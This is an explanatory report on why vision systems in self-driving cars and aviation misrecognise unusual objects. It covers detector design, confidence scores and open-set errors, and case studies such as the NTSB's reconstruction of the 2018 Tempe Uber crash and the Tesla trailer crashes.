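# Misrecognition of unusual objects by vision systems in self-driving cars and aviation

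## How machine vision recognises objects, and how recognition goes wrong

Machine vision uses cameras, other sensors and software to identify which objects are in a scene and where. Self-driving cars depend on it to turn and stop. Airports use it to watch runways and check baggage, and manufacturers build it into drones and some aircraft. It works best on common objects in common places. A chair lying upside down on the floor is harder. A person recognises it at a glance, but a program may label it a backpack. Boris Katz, a computer scientist at MIT, gave this example in Axios' 2019 news report *An obstacle course to make AI better*. The report covers ObjectNet, a test that researchers at MIT and IBM built from 50,000 photographs of 313 household objects in odd poses and settings. The leading programs of the day performed 40–45% worse on it.

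Programs have improved a great deal since then, but the difficulty behind the result remains, because they learn from examples and nobody can collect examples of everything. Misrecognition means missing an object, giving it the wrong label, or reporting one that is not there.

### From the sensor to the brakes

*To New Beginnings*, a survey of driving software by Stratil, Fent and colleagues (2025), divides a self-driving car's work into sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception of other road users consists of detection, tracking and prediction.

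Recognition starts with raw measurements from sensors. A camera records colour and fine detail but does not measure distance directly. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections, so an echo that returns after 400 billionths of a second comes from 60 metres away. This produces a cloud of points, each with a measured position, and works equally well in the dark. Radar uses radio waves, measures speed as well as distance, and works in fog and heavy rain. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, combines all three. Waymo (2021) gave its lidar's range as 300 metres, and Waymo (2026) described a newer sensor set that also has microphones to pick up sirens. The camera may record the man with the mattress as little more than a pale rectangle, and the lidar may record him as a slab with two legs under it.

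Detection locates an object, usually by outputting a box with a position, a size and a heading. Classification assigns the box to one category, such as "pedestrian". Many detectors do both in a single pass, but the distinction matters because a car can steer around an object without classifying it, as long as it has detected it.

A single bounding box doesn't show how an object is moving, so tracking software links detections of the same object over time into a track. If the box around a walking man moves 0.7 metres in half a second, his speed is 1.4 metres per second. The Kalman filter, a common tool for tracking, predicts where each object will be next, compares the prediction with the new detection and corrects its estimate.

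The label matters at this step because it can determine whether the system keeps tracking the same object. The research system in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) extends a track only with detections of the same class and treats every barrier as stationary. If the mattress changes the label from "pedestrian" to "barrier", such a system loses the object's history by starting a new track, and treats the object as stationary. Commercial trackers follow other rules, but a similar loss of history after a change of label preceded the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

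The prediction stage extends the man's track and estimates that in two seconds he will be 2.8 metres further on, in the car's lane. The planning stage selects a manoeuvre, such as braking or passing behind him, and the control stage operates the brakes and steering. Each stage takes its input from the one before, so an early mistake carries through to all the later stages. Stratil and colleagues count this accumulation of errors among the main weaknesses of software built from separate modules.

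Several companies have moved away from that design. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end system, which is trained on the driving task as a whole, and how the start-up Wayve trained a single network for the same purpose. Waymo also trains its system end to end but keeps distinct components. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a fast component fuses the sensor data and outputs objects, while a slower vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets rare scenes. A network with no intermediate outputs can still miss the man or misjudge his path, but it is much harder for an engineer to find out which happened.

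### Labels and scores

A detector learns from pictures in which annotators have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes and labels come close to the annotators'. The annotations are themselves uncertain. Brian Ziebart, a computer scientist interviewed in *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018), expects ten annotators to draw ten different boxes around the same object.

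The annotators choose from a label set, a fixed and usually short list of categories. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which presented a large public dataset from Waymo's cars, describes labels for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. nuScenes, another widely used dataset, has ten: car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, motorcycle, traffic cone and barrier. Deniz and Koçyiğit point out that a detector trained on ten classes has no way to report an eleventh. The nuScenes list leaves out police vehicles, so a detector's score falls if it draws an accurate box around a police car.

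Some newer detectors accept free text instead of a fixed list. Deniz and Koçyiğit typed class names into SAM3, a model that outlines every instance of a named thing in an image, and used lidar to place the outlines in space. SAM3 found and correctly named 84% of the objects in range. The full system scored 0.298 on the standard accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect, against 0.596 for a conventionally trained lidar detector. Deniz and Koçyiğit attribute the largest part of the gap to imprecise measurement of the boxes around objects. By contrast, *OV3D-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors that work from a single camera image, finds that they place objects better than they name them. Neither result shows how well these detectors handle odd objects. The nuScenes scoring covers only that dataset's ten ordinary classes, and SAM3 needs someone to supply a name such as "mattress" beforehand.

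Each detection also carries a confidence score, normally between 0 and 1, and engineers set a threshold below which the software ignores it. The choice trades one kind of error for another. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolkit for diagnosing detectors, set out the two standard measures:

- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- recall = correct detections ÷ all real objects

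A detection counts as correct if its label matches and its box overlaps the annotator's box enough, which usually means that the shared area is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians. At a high threshold, the detector outputs 80 boxes, of which 76 are right, so precision is 0.95 and recall is 0.76. At a low threshold, it outputs 120 boxes, of which 90 are right, so recall rises to 0.90 and precision falls to 0.75. Real results follow the same pattern. When Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered their threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of boxes rose from 143,012 to 277,291, in scenes with about 122,000 annotated objects. Many of those boxes must be errors, duplicates or things outside the scoring. Yet the overall accuracy score rose, and pedestrians were among the classes that gained most, because the model had been giving small objects low scores.

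A confidence score of 0.9 may mean roughly a 90% chance of being right when the material is familiar, but it is less reliable when the object is not. In a common design, the scores for all labels must add up to one, so a wrong label can score high even when the object fits none of them. In Davey's interview, Ziebart complains that models' confidence scores stay high on inputs that look nothing like their training data, whereas a human driver who spots an unknown object would slow down and watch what other cars do. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution and have developed many methods to try to flag them.

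### What makes an object unusual

The simplest case is a kind of object that is new to the system. For *COOOL*, AlShami, Kalita and colleagues (2024) assembled 200 dashcam videos containing hazards that ordinary label sets leave out, including kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) notes that even a perfect detector would become outdated, because manufacturers keep releasing vehicles that look different. People's appearance changes too, and *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) gives the example of a pedestrian in costume. Waymo simulates situations missing from its recordings, such as an encounter with an elephant (Waymo, 2026).

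A familiar object can also appear in an unusual position, such as an upside-down chair, or in an unusual setting. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) gives the example of a tree in the middle of the street. It also includes familiar objects in unusual numbers, such as the crowd at a demonstration.

Sometimes an object and its position are both ordinary, but its meaning for the driver has changed. A police officer at a junction looks much like any other pedestrian, but the officer's raised hand overrides the traffic light. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where a sensible driver would turn round despite having room to pass. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a single vehicle that calls for different responses in different situations. An approaching car must stop if the vehicle blocks the lane, but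 should give way if it is in the middle of a junction and pass carefully if there is enough space alongside.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, offer a definition that does without examples. Let x be a sensor reading and y its correct label. The pair is a corner case, the trade's word for a rare and difficult situation, if

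P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the data on which engineers trained the system. On this view an object is unusual for a particular system, whatever people make of it. An earlier catalogue lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, yet BMW and Daimler had systems that drove themselves only in traffic jams. The definition also implies a remedy, since an object stops being a corner case once enough examples of it are in the training data.

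It fits new objects well, fits familiar objects in odd places only partly, and mostly does not fit changes of meaning. Schmidt and colleagues note that a tree in the road is not a corner case for a model that ignores location. As an example of a change of meaning, a training set may contain a thousand police officers correctly labelled as pedestrians, but training on those labels will not make the car obey one. Schmidt and colleagues exclude situations where the difficulty lies in behaviour, and Luo and colleagues argue that, for this reason, a catalogue of objects and appearances cannot test planning.

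Fog, darkness and sensor faults are a different problem from unusual objects. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) distinguishes a change in how the input looks (covariate shift) from a change in what it contains (semantic shift). A cyclist in fog is still an ordinary object, but fog can make the image differ from the training data as much as an unusual object would.

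### Four kinds of failure

A missed detection occurs when the system does not register a real object. For example, it may produce no box above the threshold for a cyclist in dark clothes under a broken street lamp, and the car then drives on as if the lane were empty.

In a labelling error, the car detects the object but puts it in the wrong category. If the car classifies a mobility scooter as a motorcycle, it is unlikely to hit the scooter, but its prediction software will forecast a motorcycle's speed and turns.

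A false alarm is a report of an object or danger that does not exist. Deniz and Koçyiğit found that the text prompt "person" also produced outlines around figures on advertising billboards, so they changed it to "pedestrian". A car that brakes hard for a poster on a fast road endangers whoever is behind it, so engineers cannot simply set the threshold as low as possible.

The remaining failure is to detect an object correctly but respond to it wrongly. For example, the system may locate an officer at a junction correctly and label them "pedestrian", but the car still drives through the green light past the officer's raised hand. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists interpreting an officer's hand signals as a use for the company's vision-language model.

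Standard detector tests measure only some of these failures. Bolya and colleagues sort detector errors into six types. Three correspond to missed detections, wrong labels and false alarms. The other three are a misplaced box with the right label, a misplaced box with the wrong label, and an extra box for an object already detected. The scheme does not include wrong responses, because the test ends before any car has to act.

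Luo and colleagues tested the later step by editing hazards into 3,181 real street scenes and giving the results to seven planning programs. The planned path entered the hazard area in 78–92% of the scenes, depending on the program. These figures cannot be used as accident rates, because the test ran research programs on altered pictures and no car moved. They also don't show why the programs failed, because the score depends only on the path. A program that never detected the hazard scores the same as one that detected it and planned a path through it.

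### Accident and intent

Most unusual objects are not meant to deceive vision systems. Waymo's 2021 account mentions stop signs that a camera picks up in a shop window's reflection or in an advertisement on the back of a bus, and explains that lidar helps to show these are not real signs. Researchers call it an adversarial attack when someone sticks patches on a real stop sign so that software will read it as a different sign. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates such attacks from natural shifts in the data when it defines its test scenes.

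A long driving record gives some indication of how often natural oddities cause trouble, because they turn up at some rate, however low. But even a clean record over millions of miles gives little assurance against an attacker, who looks for one input that fails and can then use it repeatedly. The same object can be a natural oddity or an attack, depending on intent. For example, a stop sign printed on a bus is an advertisement, but hanging the same print beside a road to halt traffic is an attack.

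### Who acts on the output

The harm a misrecognition causes depends on who or what acts on it, and can range from a nuisance to a death. Driver assistance can steer, brake or keep its distance, but a human must supervise it and notice any object the software misses. The standards body SAE International classes a system that handles both steering and speed under such supervision as Level 2. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set limits of place, speed and weather, known as its operational design domain. This concept also matters when aviation authorities certify vision systems. At Level 4, nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over, so the system needs its own fallback, such as stopping.

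Waymo argues that companies cannot reach Level 4 simply by improving a Level 2 product, because people who supervise a car may handle awkward situations without realising it. Waymo competes with firms that take this route, so it is not neutral, but the mechanism is plausible. If a driver brakes for a mattress just before the software would have failed to brake, the failure may never appear in the data.

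Aviation has a similar divide between systems that advise a person and systems that steer. A camera on an airport mast can send its picture to a tower controller, with software that draws a frame around each moving aircraft or vehicle. If a frame is missing, the controller still has the picture, a radio and often a radar display to help decide whether the runway is clear. A drone that steers by its own camera can fly into a wire its software misses, unless another sensor or a remote pilot prevents it.

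## Objects outside the system's categories and the Tempe crash

When a detector encounters an object outside its label set, it usually either gives the object a familiar label or treats it as background and reports nothing. Engineers can add a label for everything else, but a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed that such a label helps only if the rest of the software handles it sensibly.

### Why an unknown object gets a familiar name

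The last stage of a typical classifier produces one raw score for each label. The scores can be any size, including negative, so the software converts them into probabilities with a function called softmax. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, defines it as

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) ÷ Σₖ exp(oₖ),

where oᵢ is the raw score for label i and the sum runs over all the labels. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one.

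Suppose a classifier scores an object 2.0 for vehicle, 1.0 for pedestrian and 0.1 for bicycle. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and softmax divides each by their total, about 11.2, to give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Now suppose the object resembles none of the three and every score drops by 5, to −3.0, −4.0 and −4.9. The exponentials fall to 0.050, 0.018 and 0.007, and their total falls to about 0.076. The probabilities are still 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, because subtracting 5 from every score divides each exponential and the total by the same number, e⁵, or about 148. *The Z-loss* (2016), a paper on training classifiers, notes this property of softmax in passing.

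The evidence for every label has fallen sharply, but the planning software still receives the same "vehicle, 0.66" because softmax measures only how far the best label is ahead of the others. The drop does appear in the total that softmax divides by, so some methods for flagging unknown objects use scores that measure total evidence.

The scores for a real object need not fall evenly. If the gap between them narrows, the confidence drops and gives some warning. But the gap may widen if the object shares features with one label in particular. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives the example of a detector that has never seen a zebra and calls it a horse. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) reports that Dhamija and colleagues studied popular detectors and found that they often gave objects of unseen classes a known label with high confidence.

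### Why an unknown object can disappear

Some detectors score each label separately, so the confidence values need not add up to one. In these detectors, the drop of 5 in the raw score, from 2.0 to −3.0, lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.05. A confidence of 0.05 would normally fall below the threshold, so the detector would draw no box around an object that a softmax detector would have mislabeled.

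Training can also teach a detector to ignore objects outside its label set. Suppose several training pictures show a mattress dumped at the kerb. "Mattress" is not in the label set, so the annotators draw no box around it. Training typically treats a region without a box as background and penalises the detector for reporting anything there, so the detector learns to ignore mattresses. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) notes that detectors, unlike simple image classifiers, have this difficulty because their training pictures already contain unlabelled unknown objects, which are easy to confuse with background.

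*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) distinguishes objects that appear in training pictures but belong to none of the detector's classes ("known unknowns") from objects that appear in no training picture ("unknown unknowns"). A detector can learn to separate known unknowns from the classes on its list, but nobody can train it on unknown unknowns. Tests often fail to distinguish the two. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) criticizes the usual evaluation methods for not checking whether a supposedly unknown object was in the background of the training pictures.

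An object that the first stage misses is harder to recover later than one it misnames, because a misnamed object still has a box that other software can examine to check the name. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a detector of unknown objects is undermined if the model before it never passes on the region containing the object. Making the first stage report more can also cause false alarms. In tests of lidar software on objects such as armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that two older methods also flagged ordinary tree trunks as unknown.

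In principle, a label for everything else avoids both outcomes, because the software can keep the object's bounding box without classifying it as a horse. Uber's test cars had such a label in 2018.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated driving system developed by Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, was driving a Volvo XC90 north on Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking a bicycle across the road from the car's left to its right, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

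The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the system registered. The car carried lidar, radar and cameras, and the system reported no fault in any of them. The system could label a detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.

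The software then used the object's label to predict its movement. It assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and combined this goal with the vehicle's earlier positions to predict a path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stand still and did not treat it as an obstacle unless it was already in the car's way.

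| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
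| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away and kept detecting her until the crash. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had recorded a full second of her movement, but when the system changed her label from "other" to "vehicle", it stopped using that record to predict her path. The same thing happened at every later change of label. The system therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling with the traffic.

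Keeping the history would not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use a little history, but it still predicted that Herzberg would continue along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. At 1.5 seconds the label was "other" again, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. That plan would have been reasonable for a box lying in the road, but Herzberg was walking to the right.

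The system had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, but Herzberg was on foot pushing a bicycle and did not fit neatly into either "pedestrian" or "bicyclist". The NTSB's published account does not establish why her label switched. It does identify another gap in the software, which did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* took this to mean that the system could classify people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a narrower limit. The system could identify pedestrians elsewhere and might predict a crossing from their speed, but only if it continuously labelled them as pedestrians, and it never gave Herzberg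 that label.

### One second without braking

The system detected a collision course only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did not brake for one second because of a feature Uber had designed, called action suppression.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk). In an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If the danger remained after the delay and braking within the limits could still prevent the crash, the car braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe.

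Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently. This fear had some basis. In the 18 months before Tempe, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind (the NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking). The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable.

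The system's own limits show how early it needed to act. At 45 mph the car travels 20.1 metres per second, and the stop has two parts:

- Building up to full permitted braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds. The car covers 25.9 metres and slows to 15.2 metres per second.
- Stopping from there at 7 m/s² takes 15.2² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.5 metres.

The total stopping distance is about 42 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at 45 mph, so it had to start braking at least that long before impact to stop before reaching Herzberg. At that point the system classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, and it did not register the collision course until 0.9 seconds later.

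By then she was about 22 metres away. The same arithmetic suggests that if the car had braked immediately within its limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph, because the jerk limit barely lets braking force build up in that distance. So the one-second suppression of braking made less difference than its notoriety suggests, and the limits made more. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres, just short of her. That distance doesn't account for the moment real brakes need to respond, so a slow impact is more likely than none.

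Volvo had equipped the XC90 with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled in autonomous mode because the two sets of radars used the same frequency and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support by repeating the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

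### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed the car to brake even when braking could not prevent a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With braking still at 7 m/s², the higher jerk limit shortens the stopping distance at 45 mph to about 32 metres. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, after moving its own radars to another frequency.

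Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The company reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It said the software began braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash. The distances are consistent with this claim, since the car would travel 80 metres in four seconds at 45 mph and needed far less than that to stop.

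This is still the company's own claim about a crash that its engineers had spent months studying. The new version also contained other changes, so it is unclear which one made the difference. Because the software labelled her correctly from the start, the simulation provides little evidence of how the car would respond when an object's label keeps switching, which is the most important case for unusual objects. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

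### The causes the NTSB named

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, rather than the software. It said her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme for the whole drive. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked afterwards.

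The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. That estimate looks cautious, because it allows 2.1 seconds for the car to stop at 0.92 g, while at full speed the car covers its stopping distance in about 1.1 seconds. The street lighting was also adequate. When police re-enacted the scene four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away, although he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

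The NTSB's list of contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and its failure to guard against complacency, the well-documented tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

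This ranking follows from how the NTSB saw the software. It expected a system under development to misclassify things, and asked what Uber had in place for when that happened. But it is hard to excuse, on any view, that the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, their operators met jaywalkers routinely, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for those encounters.

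### Objects that nobody listed

Few other cases are documented in this much detail. As of April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only two completed investigations, Tempe and a 2017 crash involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas, and two open ones, both involving Waymo cars. For most other encounters with odd objects, the public evidence is videos and news reports, which show what the car did but not what its software registered.

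Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive*, reported on a Tesla owner who tried to cross the United States in a nearly new Model Y using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's driver assistance system. About 60 miles after leaving San Diego, the car ran over a piece of metal on a Californian freeway at speed, bounced into the air and needed $22,000 of repairs. Even afterwards, people disagreed about what the object was. CleanTechnica's *Coast-to-Coast Tesla Full Self-Driving Trip Comes With $22,000 Bill After 60 Miles* (2025) calls it a metal ramp, and Futurism's *Bumpy Road* calls it some kind of girder. In the video, the passenger at first thinks it looks like roadkill.

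The car showed no visible reaction before it hit the object. This is equally consistent with a detector that treated the metal as background and a system that registered something and judged it safe to drive over. The driver was responsible for supervising the car, and Electrek noted that his hands were off the wheel. Jalopnik mentions a similar failure in a test by the car magazine Edmunds, in which a 2026 Model Y did not avoid debris and the tester had to steer around it. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes another owner's drive of more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina with no interventions. That is the company's account, and one trip without interventions is very little evidence of how the system handles debris unless the car encountered some.

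A hole in the road fits a label set even less well, because detectors learn to draw boxes around objects and a hole is missing road surface. In August 2025 a robotaxi run by the Chinese company Baidu fell into a construction pit in the Yongchuan district of Chongqing with a passenger on board. According to The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing*, the pit was three metres deep, and bystanders lowered a ladder so the unhurt passenger could climb out.

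Witnesses said that barricades and warning signs surrounded the pit. If so, the car had ordinary objects to recognise before it reached the pit, and the failure may have had nothing to do with recognising the pit itself. Reuters verified where the videos were filmed but had no information on how the car got there (TimesLIVE, 2025). Baidu responded that safety was its top priority and that its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without an accident for which it was liable. Without the car's data, a missed barrier, a gap in the fence and an outdated map are all possible explanations.

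Before the Tempe crash, a car in Uber's fleet struck a bicycle-lane bollard that had bent over and was sticking out into the car's lane. Bollards are common on streets, and this one was unusual only in its position.

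## Familiar objects in unfamiliar positions and combinations

A detector trained on upright bollards may miss a bent one that any driver would recognise, even if "bollard" is in its label set. The same difficulty arises with a lorry on its side or a pickup truck hanging backwards off a tow truck. Adding labels doesn't help, because the right labels already exist.

### Why a turned object can look new

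Most image networks apply small filters across the whole picture. Filters in the early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, such as a wheel under a wing. Because the network uses the same filters everywhere, it recognizes an object fairly well wherever it appears in the picture. It usually has no comparable mechanism for rotation. A bus on its side produces different responses from an upright one, and the network learns to recognize both only if its training pictures include both.

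People rarely photograph objects from unusual angles. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, points out that few people would crouch behind a television to photograph it. The paper also tested a classifier on images of each object from 12 random angles. The classifier was right about at least one of the 12 far more often than it was right about a single image. Some gap is expected because 12 images give the classifier more chances, but one that large suggests it could recognize many of the objects only from certain angles.

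### Three experiments

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, measured the effect with 3D computer models of 20 vehicles and 10 street items such as traffic lights. They rendered each object on a plain background and gave the pictures to Inception-v3, a well-known classifier of the time with 1,000 labels. It named 83% of the pictures correctly from ordinary viewpoints, against 77% for real photographs, so the objects' artificial look does not explain the errors that followed. They then turned and moved the objects at random. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in 3.09% of the pictures. In some poses it labelled a fire engine a school bus or a fireboat with a confidence of 0.98.

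Small turns were enough to cause errors. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier got right, changed one setting at a time and recorded the smallest change that produced a wrong label. The median was about 10° for turning the object left or right, 8° for pitching it and 9° for rolling it.

The 3% figure is a poor measure of performance in ordinary driving. Upside-down fire engines count as much as upright ones, and the figure includes objects more than three times as far away as those in the ordinary views, so it combines the effect of rotating an object with the effect of making it look smaller. The classifier's median confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, so a confidence threshold would have removed many of the errors, though not the fireboat error.

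Alcorn and colleagues added difficult poses of 30 objects to the training data of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. Little of this improvement carried over to seven other objects from the same classes, where the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%.

*ObjectNet* tests vision systems on real photographs of household objects in odd poses. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. A phone app told each person which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The app chose these settings at random, so the researchers could measure the effect of each separately. Accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for room and camera angle. When the researchers counted only the easier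 settings, most of the drop in accuracy disappeared. Seven people who took the test scored around 95%, a result Barbu and colleagues call preliminary.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the classifiers should have received only the part of each picture containing the object, not the whole cluttered scene. The clutter could well account for some of the overall drop, but it explains the effect of rotation less well, since it was there whichever way up the object was. A more serious limit for this report is that ObjectNet contains no motor vehicles or people.

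Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how detectors handle objects in unusual settings by cutting objects out of some photographs and pasting them into others. In their main example, they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room. The detector, one of the strongest then available, missed the elephant at many positions and at one reported a chair. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it did not cover. The detector stopped reporting a cup and a book, and it labeled a real chair as a couch.

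Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how common this was by sliding pasted objects across 29 pictures. At 20.6% of the positions, the detector's output for the original objects no longer matched its output before the pasting well. Most of these mismatches occurred because the pasted object covered an original one. Where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5%.

The errors arise partly because the bounding box is rectangular and so includes pixels that do not belong to the object. The network also uses pixels outside the box. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. The label stayed the same when Rosenfeld and colleagues blanked out everything outside the box, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked out everything inside it except the cat. Pasting an object into a picture leaves sharp edges that real scenes lack, which may explain some of the errors. Unfamiliar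 combinations of objects cannot explain all of them, because similar errors appeared when the researchers copied an object to another place in its own photograph.

All these models date from 2018 or earlier and don't represent the software robotaxis run today. Outsiders cannot run such tests on the software in commercial cars, so newer evidence comes from public models. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to add objects to real street pictures, then tested Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a user types, with the prompt "object on the street". Even when every added object was a robot, Grounding DINO repeatedly missed the robots in certain parts of the road and found them in others. The paper concludes that an object's position affects detection more than what the object is. This is similar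 to the elephant result, although Grounding DINO has no fixed set of labels. Some of the pattern may come from the image generator, since an added object can blend into its surroundings better in some places than in others.

The choice of test pictures can also exaggerate the problem. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), researchers picked half of the images because one particular network had misidentified them. The paper acknowledges that this may bias the results against networks in general, so it also compares people and networks on the other half alone.

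### Trucks across the road

Alcorn and colleagues mention a Tesla that hit a white truck against a bright sky as a possible case of an unusual view. The crash, near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, killed the driver of the Tesla, a 2015 Model S. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the truck was pulling a refrigerated trailer and turning left across the car's side of the highway. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, found that Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was on and that the emergency braking system gave no warning.

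Automotive Fleet reported the NTSB's findings that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path and that the system could not do so. This points to the system's design, rather than the view, as the explanation. The side of a truck is common in photographs, but it was unusual for this system because it stretched across the car's lane, and the designers had not planned for crossing traffic. The bright sky may have made matters worse, but a better classifier alone would have helped little if no later part of the system could act on its output.

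The same kind of crash happened at Delray Beach, Florida, early on 1 March 2019. Heavy Duty Trucking, citing the NTSB's early findings, reported that a truck pulled out of a private driveway across the path of a Tesla Model 3. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver, and stopped about 490 metres further on. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* says the truck was moving at about 11 mph and the car hit the trailer just behind its middle. If the trailer was 53 feet long, a common American length, its front half took about 1.6 seconds to cross the car's path, after the tractor had already crossed.

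The NTSB worked out the truck's speed from the car's forward-facing video. So the camera recorded the truck well enough for investigators to measure its movement, and the failure came at some later stage.

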